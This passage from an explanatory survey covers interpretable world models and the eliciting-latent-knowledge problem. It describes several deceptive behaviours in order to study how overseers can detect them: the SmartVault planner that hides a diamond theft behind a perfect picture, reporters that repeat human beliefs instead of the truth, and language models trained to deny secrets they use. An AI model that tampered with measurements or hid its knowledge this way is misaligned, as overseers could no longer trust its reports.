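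Fixed categories would be less informative. If a person sorts recordings into "1 to 2" and "2 to 3", every speed in the first group is labelled with the midpoint, 1.5, and the best encoder under this loss outputs 1.5 for all of them. A loss that penalises only values outside the interval would not favour the midpoint, but it would let the encoder replace a speed s between 1 and 2 with 1 + (s − 1)², which turns 1.5 into 1.25 without violating any label. With two variables, a swirl could also mix speed and angle slightly, as long as each stays within its interval. The variables would keep their names and approximate units, with errors smaller than one interval width.

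Errors that always point the same way are worse because they don't cancel. If the labels overstate all distances by 10%, the car's computed speeds are also 10% too high, and the learned L is 0.33 metres instead of 0.3. The predictions then match the labels perfectly, so nothing in training reveals the mistake. The experiments did not include errors of this kind.

### Three case studies

The team tested PIWM on cart-pole, Lunar Lander and Donkey Car, a platform for small self-driving racing cars. Each dataset has 60,000 trajectories of at least 50 steps. The team used interval widths of 0, 5 and 10%, and compared PIWM with an LSTM and a transformer without physical equations, DVBF (a latent dynamics model), SindyC (SINDy with actions), and two models that encode physical quantities directly from images, Vid2Para and GokuNet.

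On 30-step rollouts in Donkey Car, both two-stage versions predicted the physical state better than the LSTM, the transformer, DVBF and SindyC. The discrete two-stage version was the most accurate and stable of these. The one-stage continuous version did about as well, and the one-stage discrete version did worse but still beat Vid2Para and GokuNet. DVBF and SindyC used physical variables from PIWM's continuous encoder, so much of PIWM's advantage over them probably comes from using the known equation.

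Mao and colleagues report that the learned parameters were close to the true ones in cart-pole and Lunar Lander at all interval widths. Nobody knows the true parameters for Donkey Car, so the evidence for parameter recovery comes only from the two simulated games.

Another test shows the effect of interval width most clearly. The team passed PIWM's reconstructed images to a pretrained controller and checked its actions. The first four columns show how often the action was right, and the last two show the average size of the error in Donkey Car's continuous actions.

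| PIWM version | Lander, exact labels | Lander, 10% width | Cart-pole, exact labels | Cart-pole, 10% width | Donkey Car, exact labels | Donkey Car, 10% width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-stage, continuous | 93.0% | 87.1% | 98.0% | 94.0% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| One-stage, discrete | 85.5% | 78.3% | 95.0% | 87.2% | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Two-stage, continuous | 86.2% | 80.0% | 95.5% | 88.0% | 0.15 | 0.22 |
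| Two-stage, discrete | 91.5% | 84.5% | 97.2% | 92.5% | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Intervals of 10% lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points. Mao and colleagues describe the actions as largely unperturbed, which seems generous for Lunar Lander, where 13 to 22% of them were wrong with these intervals. They also recommend the two-stage discrete version, although the one-stage continuous version did slightly better in every column. The two-stage discrete version encoded the physical state most accurately, which is a stronger argument for choosing it.

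### Four principles and the evidence for them

Peper and colleagues generalised this approach into four principles. They tested each on cart-pole and Lunar Lander with an image autoencoder and an LSTM. The baseline had 64 latent variables and labels for only the first few.

1. Organise the latent state by function, for example with separate parts for physics and appearance. Splitting the encoder into an image part and a state part lowered the error of long rollouts in both games.
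2. Make the latent state respond to changes in the image as a person would expect. If an edit g moves the lander to the right, the latent position should move by a matching amount k, and training penalises ‖h(g(x)) − k(h(x))‖². This lowered the error at all horizons on Lunar Lander but helped little on cart-pole.
3. Use every available kind of label, whether exact, approximate or indirect. Starting from a model with labels only for positions and angles, the team added velocities estimated from them. The error fell at all horizons in both games.
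4. Divide the generated image among several small decoders, because methods that verify a network's behaviour mathematically cannot handle large ones.

The evidence for the fourth principle is weak. On cart-pole, three small decoders had 28% fewer parameters than one large one, but the error rose from 0.029 to 0.052. On Lunar Lander they had 78% fewer, and a measure of image similarity fell from 0.87 to 0.63, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of comparable quality. The small decoders received only the physical state, while the large one received the full latent state, so part of the loss may come from scenery that the physical state leaves out. Peper and colleagues also did not carry out the verification that the smaller decoders are supposed to make possible.

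They also rated 48 existing world models and found none with both a strongly interpretable state and strongly interpretable dynamics. Some ratings are lenient. For example, the neural state variables from the pendulum videos received the top rating for state interpretability, although the researchers who found them could not identify two of the four variables for the double pendulum.

### Grounding LeWorldModel in a robot's own sensors

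Sensors in a robot's joints already record the joint angles, which are part of the robot's state. In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used these measurements as labels to improve LeWorldModel. They first confirmed that, in a simulated task with a robot arm and a cube, probes could barely read the gripper's rotation about the vertical axis from the latent state (a correlation of at most 0.11). LeWorldModel's developers had also seen this gap. Latent prediction does not penalise an encoder for leaving this rotation out.

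The PSG-JEPA model keeps LeWorldModel's encoder, transition function and SIGReg penalty, and adds two small networks, called heads, that are used only during training. The state head predicts the robot's joint angles, gripper state and gripper pose from a single latent state. The transition head receives two latent states, one to three steps apart, and predicts how much each joint angle changed between them. The loss includes the errors of both heads with a weight of 0.1, so they also shape the encoder.

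The transition head predicts the net change between two latent states rather than the actions taken between them, because different actions can produce the same change. For example, a joint that moves 5 degrees forward and 3 degrees back ends up in the same place as one that moves forward by 1 degree twice. The net change is 2 degrees in both cases, so the transition head always has a single correct answer.

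With both heads, the correlation for gripper rotation rose to 0.94 with a linear probe and 0.98 with a nonlinear one. A version trained to predict actions stayed at 0.11 or below. Frozen features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, reached about 0.5. The improvement shows that the encoder can extract the rotation from new images, but it is expected because the state head trained the encoder on the same quantity the probe tests.

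### Better control, but not because the state is readable

Yan and colleagues then trained a small planner to choose actions from the current latent state and the latent state of a goal image. After five passes through the data, the planner reached 95.0% of goals with PSG-JEPA and 80.7% with LeWorldModel. Even after 100 passes, it reached 89.7% with LeWorldModel. On a real two-armed robot, policies built on PSG-JEPA succeeded in 79.3% of trials across three tasks, compared with 60.0% for those built on LeWorldModel.

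Removing one head at a time shows where the gains come from. The first column is the average correlation of linear probes for the robot's state. The last column is the success rate on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated manipulation tasks.

| Model | State probe | Planning, 5 passes | LIBERO-Goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeWorldModel | 0.68 | 80.7% | 77.7% |
| State head only | 0.93 | 81.3% | 80.3% |
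| Transition head only | 0.69 | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Both heads | 0.94 | 95.0% | 85.3% |

The state head makes the robot's state much more readable but hardly improves planning. The transition head does the opposite, perhaps because, like the planner, it must work out from two latent states how the arm should move. On LIBERO-Goal, the full model did best, but its results varied by several points between runs, and the two single-head versions differed by no more than that.

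The planner never uses the transition function, so its success does not show that the dynamics improved. In a separate test of 30-step rollouts, the squared latent error fell by 67% on the cube task and by 39% on a more complex scene. This is encouraging, but the two models have different latent states, so the lower error need not mean better predictions of the cube. A robot's joints follow its commands closely, so a latent state that holds more information about the joints may be easier to predict.

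PSG-JEPA also constrains its latent state much less than PIWM does. The labels apply to the output of a head, not to the latent numbers, so any change of coordinates that the heads can undo is still possible. No single latent number is assigned to a named physical quantity, so an engineer who wants to monitor the gripper must keep the state head or train a new probe.

### What happens to everything without a name

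In both models, someone has to choose the variables. A robot's joint sensors provide labels for the arm but not for a knife on the table. Mao and colleagues expect the visual part of PIWM's latent state to encode whatever the named variables leave out, including background motion and other moving objects. The known equation does not cover these. If a second car enters the track, its position might be encoded in the visual part, but a safety monitor that reads only the named variables would miss it.

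A parameter's name can also become wrong when the equation is incomplete. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that learned parameters may partly compensate for missing effects such as tyre slip. A car whose front tyres slip turns less than the bicycle model predicts, and training can reduce the error by increasing L. An engineer would then read L as the length of the car, although its value partly reflects tyre slip.

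PIWM's forecasts of physical variables depend only on the named variables, the action and the learned parameters. PSG-JEPA's transition function uses the whole latent state, so the gripper rotation may not determine the forecast even if it can be read from that state, as the drag results in PokeWorld showed. Yan and colleagues did not test for this. They could change the encoded rotation by 30 degrees and check whether the rollout continues with the gripper at the new angle.

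## The SmartVault thought experiment: when people cannot check what the latent state means

PIWM and PSG-JEPA learned to identify physical variables from measurements, so their approach works only if someone can make those measurements. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask what to do when people can't tell whether a label is right. Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond.

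A dynamics model, called the predictor, receives camera images and a planned sequence of actions for the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show. A planner runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the video. If a plan ends with the diamond gone and a perfect picture of it in front of the camera, they will approve the plan.

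The predictor's latent state might contain evidence of the trick, because the predictor must account for the picture in front of the lens to predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond. It is less certain that the state also represents the theft. As in PokeWorld, training favours encoding a fact only if it improves the predictions. Encoding the theft could improve them if, for example, the picture could later fall down, but a theft behind a perfect picture might never change an image. Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to facts that the predictor uses, and call the task of getting a model to report them eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

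### Two reporters that agree on every training question

The obvious approach is to train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's latent state. People supply the answers for simple situations where they are sure what happened, and hope that the reporter will also answer correctly in situations they can't judge.

Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. For instance, if the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe. Here are their answers to "Is the diamond in the room?"

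| Situation | In training? | Camera shows | Translator | Simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing happens | yes | diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | yes | empty pedestal | no | no |
| A thief hides the theft behind a crooked photograph | yes | crooked photograph | no | no |
| A thief hides the theft behind a perfect picture | no | diamond | no | yes |

The translator and the simulator have the same training loss when the labels are correct, so minimising the loss doesn't favour the translator. If people mislabel some videos, the simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

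One remedy is to have a person stage hidden thefts and label them truthfully. A reporter that imitates someone watching the video would then get some answers wrong. But another reporter could work out what an extremely careful person would conclude after checking for every trick people can think of. It would fail only on tricks that rely on physics no person understands, which the staged thefts would not include.

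### Penalties on the simulator, and how each could fail

If the training answers can't separate the two reporters, a penalty on how the reporter computes its answers might. Penalising complexity would favour the translator only if it is simpler than the simulator. It may be, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people interpret videos, while the translator needs only the links between the predictor's variables and a few human concepts. But those links get more complex as the predictor's concepts move further from ours, while the simulator's size depends only on people. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, a rule for counting the people in a room could be longer than a model of human judgement.

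A penalty on computation time has a similar problem. The translator can reuse results that the predictor has already computed, whereas the simulator has to analyze the video again. But if the predictor has 10 trillion variables and an answer depends on many of them, even a brief lookup of each adds up to a long computation. The simulator's computation time doesn't grow with the predictor's size, provided that the training questions don't require very hard reasoning. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less conclusive, because a cleverly chosen set of harder questions might make translation faster than simulation.

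"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that use variables computed late in the prediction. The simulator needs the final images, which the predictor presumably works out after it works out what happens in the room. The penalty can fail if a thief first rigs the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if the rigging works. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain that the diamond will be safe. A reporter that says "yes" as soon as either is certain can answer earlier than the translator, and it will miss the theft.

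In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but it had a counterexample to each of the main families. One family required that a small change in the world produce only a small change in the reporter's answers. If a thief puts up a screen slightly faster on each attempt, the simulator's answer flips abruptly once the screen is too fast for the camera, while the translator's stays the same. The requirement fails if the predictor describes the world in something like sentences, because inserting "not" changes the latent state only slightly but changes its meaning a lot. Whether a reporter's answers change smoothly depends on the coordinates of the latent state, which training does not determine.

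These counterexamples show only that the penalties could fail. Christiano and colleagues reject any method that could fail because they want one that works whatever form the predictor takes. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at about 50%.

### Natural latents: when a translation must exist

The translator assumes that human concepts are functions of the predictor's variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a condition under which this must be true. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

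- Mediation: for anyone who has the value of Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each observation is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. Any sizeable portion of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the exact motion of the molecules in one portion gives almost no further information about those in a distant one.

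The theorem states that if Λ is natural, it is a function of any latent variable Bob chooses that satisfies mediation. Both observations contain the value of Λ, and Bob's variable accounts for everything they have in common, so it must contain Λ too. The converse also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. A latent variable that Alice can recover from every possible choice must therefore be a function of each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Bob's variable is also natural, each determines the other, so they can differ only by an invertible relabelling, such as Celsius for kelvin.

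The theorem allows for small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits of uncertainty. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem's bound is twice this figure, so knowing the coin's bias must leave no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

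Even a small error is a problem for the SmartVault. Let X₁ and X₂ be two stretches of video, and suppose that one in 1,000 videos showing a diamond conceals a theft. Either stretch then leaves at most about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, and the theorem's bound is about 0.023 bits. Bob's variable could meet that bound without containing any information about hidden thefts. A planner that searches for videos that look good may also make such thefts much more common than in training.

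A natural latent variable may also be hard to find. The theorem proves that a translation exists, but Wentworth and Lorell say that the two sides still have to work out which words refer to which variables. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent variable.

### Experiments with language models

Researchers have mostly tested ELK on language models, where they can plant a fact or an error and check whether a reporter detects it. The latent state in these tests is a set of activations, the numbers a layer of the network computes.

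*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test. The researchers trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In one task, a model prompted with Bob's name should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's examples, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could have learned to read either one, much as a reporter could become a translator or a simulator.

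On Bob's examples, the best type of probe mostly gave the correct answers rather than Bob's. Its score was 89% of the way from that of a probe that reports Bob's answers to that of a probe that reports correct ones. A probe trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones got 75% of the way. These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than the SmartVault problem. The models had learned Bob's simple mistakes through a little extra training, which probably left their existing knowledge in place. A linear probe is also too simple to simulate a person by itself, so it could copy human beliefs only if the model had already computed them.

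A second test in the same study looked for unusual activity instead of answers. A detector that had seen only Alice's easy examples distinguished Bob's hard examples from Alice's with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) speculates that detecting tampering may be easier than eliciting arbitrary knowledge, because when there are several measurements, real successes and faked ones may differ in how the measurements relate to each other.

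Newer reporters are language models that take activations as input and answer in words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested such a reporter on models that use a secret but deny knowing it, which were built for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). When the secret was a word that the model hinted at but never said, the reporter named it in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. When the secret was a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. Cywiński and colleagues also got good results without reading activations, by starting the model's reply for it and letting it continue. More training can make such reporters worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes some that lost the ability to read particular concepts.

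A correct answer doesn't prove that the reporter translated the latent state. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions such as which currency a country uses. A reporter trained to read a Llama model's activations was right 64% of the time, and so was an ordinary Llama model that saw only the text.

The team then taught the target model facts about invented people. When both the people and their attributes were made up, the reporter scored 0, even though the target model had learned the facts. When the team instead shuffled realistic attributes among the people, the reporter's answers matched the attributes suggested by the names more closely than those the target model had learned. When the team taught the facts to the reporter but not the target model, the reporter still answered correctly in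 12 to 45% of cases. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values.

This reporter filled gaps with its own knowledge. That failure differs from simulating a person, but the user can't detect either one from the answers alone. However, the reporters that Karvonen and colleagues trained on more varied tasks did recover biographical facts that the target model had learned.

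### Reporters that need no human answers

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method whose main training doesn't use human answers. One network describes an activation h in words, z, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The describing network's reward is −‖h − ĥ(z)‖², where ĥ(z) is the rebuilt activation (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). A description that only repeats what a person would believe should get a low reward if the activation also contains something else.

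But a description can be false even when the reconstruction is good. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reported scores, about 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect, measure how closely lists of numbers match, not whether the description's claims are true. The describing network could also get a high reward by repeating the text the model had just processed.

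Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions contain knowledge that a model can't state. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to name a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The descriptions could be translations of knowledge already in the activations. But the network that writes them is a trained copy of Qwen3-8B, and it may have learned to infer these traits itself from what the activations preserve of the text.

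Scores for identifying a book's period rose early in training and later fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. To reduce false statements, Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage in which another language model judged the claims, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. Checkable claims became considerably more accurate, but the judge could verify claims only against the text. Claims about anything else in the model's state still depended on the reporter generalising from easy cases, as in the SmartVault.

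Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to change a model's output instead of reading its activations. They trained a model to judge users' answers to simple sums, and labelled each example with how much the evaluator would reward agreement. They then tested it with a label it had never seen in training, for an evaluator who gives no reward for agreeing with a wrong answer. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% without labels, although only six of nine training runs learned to use the labels. For many of the training labels, a truthful answer already received a higher reward than a false one, and nobody could set up such rewards for thefts that no person can detect.

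### Will large models share human concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell think that models and people already share many concepts. Children learn a word from a few examples, which suggests that they have the concept before they hear the word. Researchers find recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and engineers can merge parts of different networks into one that works. One possible reason, according to the theory, is that a natural latent variable is the smallest one that accounts for what two observations have in common, so a system that can pass on only limited information will tend to use it.

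Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, where a model's internal steps don't match anything a person would call a concept. They note that people recognise only some of what happens inside language models, and that the part they don't recognise may grow as models surpass human abilities. An AI might also predict how a society behaves using principles that don't involve what individual people believe or want.

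The experiments support a middle position. Mallen and colleagues used probes to find correct answers stored in a simple form in language models, but these models learn from human writing, which makes them unusually likely to acquire human concepts. A predictor trained on camera images is less likely to acquire them, and the evidence from such models is mixed. The Atari models stored object positions almost linearly, but nobody could identify two of the four variables learned from the double-pendulum videos.

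Even similar concepts may be hard to translate between models. When Li and colleagues trained a reporter based on a Ministral model to read Llama's activations, it answered 0 to 20% of questions correctly, depending on the category, while a reporter based on Llama answered 41 to 84% correctly. The two models may still share concepts, because the Ministral reporter could also have done poorly if the models represent the same concepts in different coordinates.

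Shared concepts would also make the direct translator simpler, so a penalty on complexity would be more likely to favour it. This would not guarantee success, because a model trained on human writing also has to predict what people believe. If its latent state contains those beliefs, a reporter can extract them as easily as the truth.
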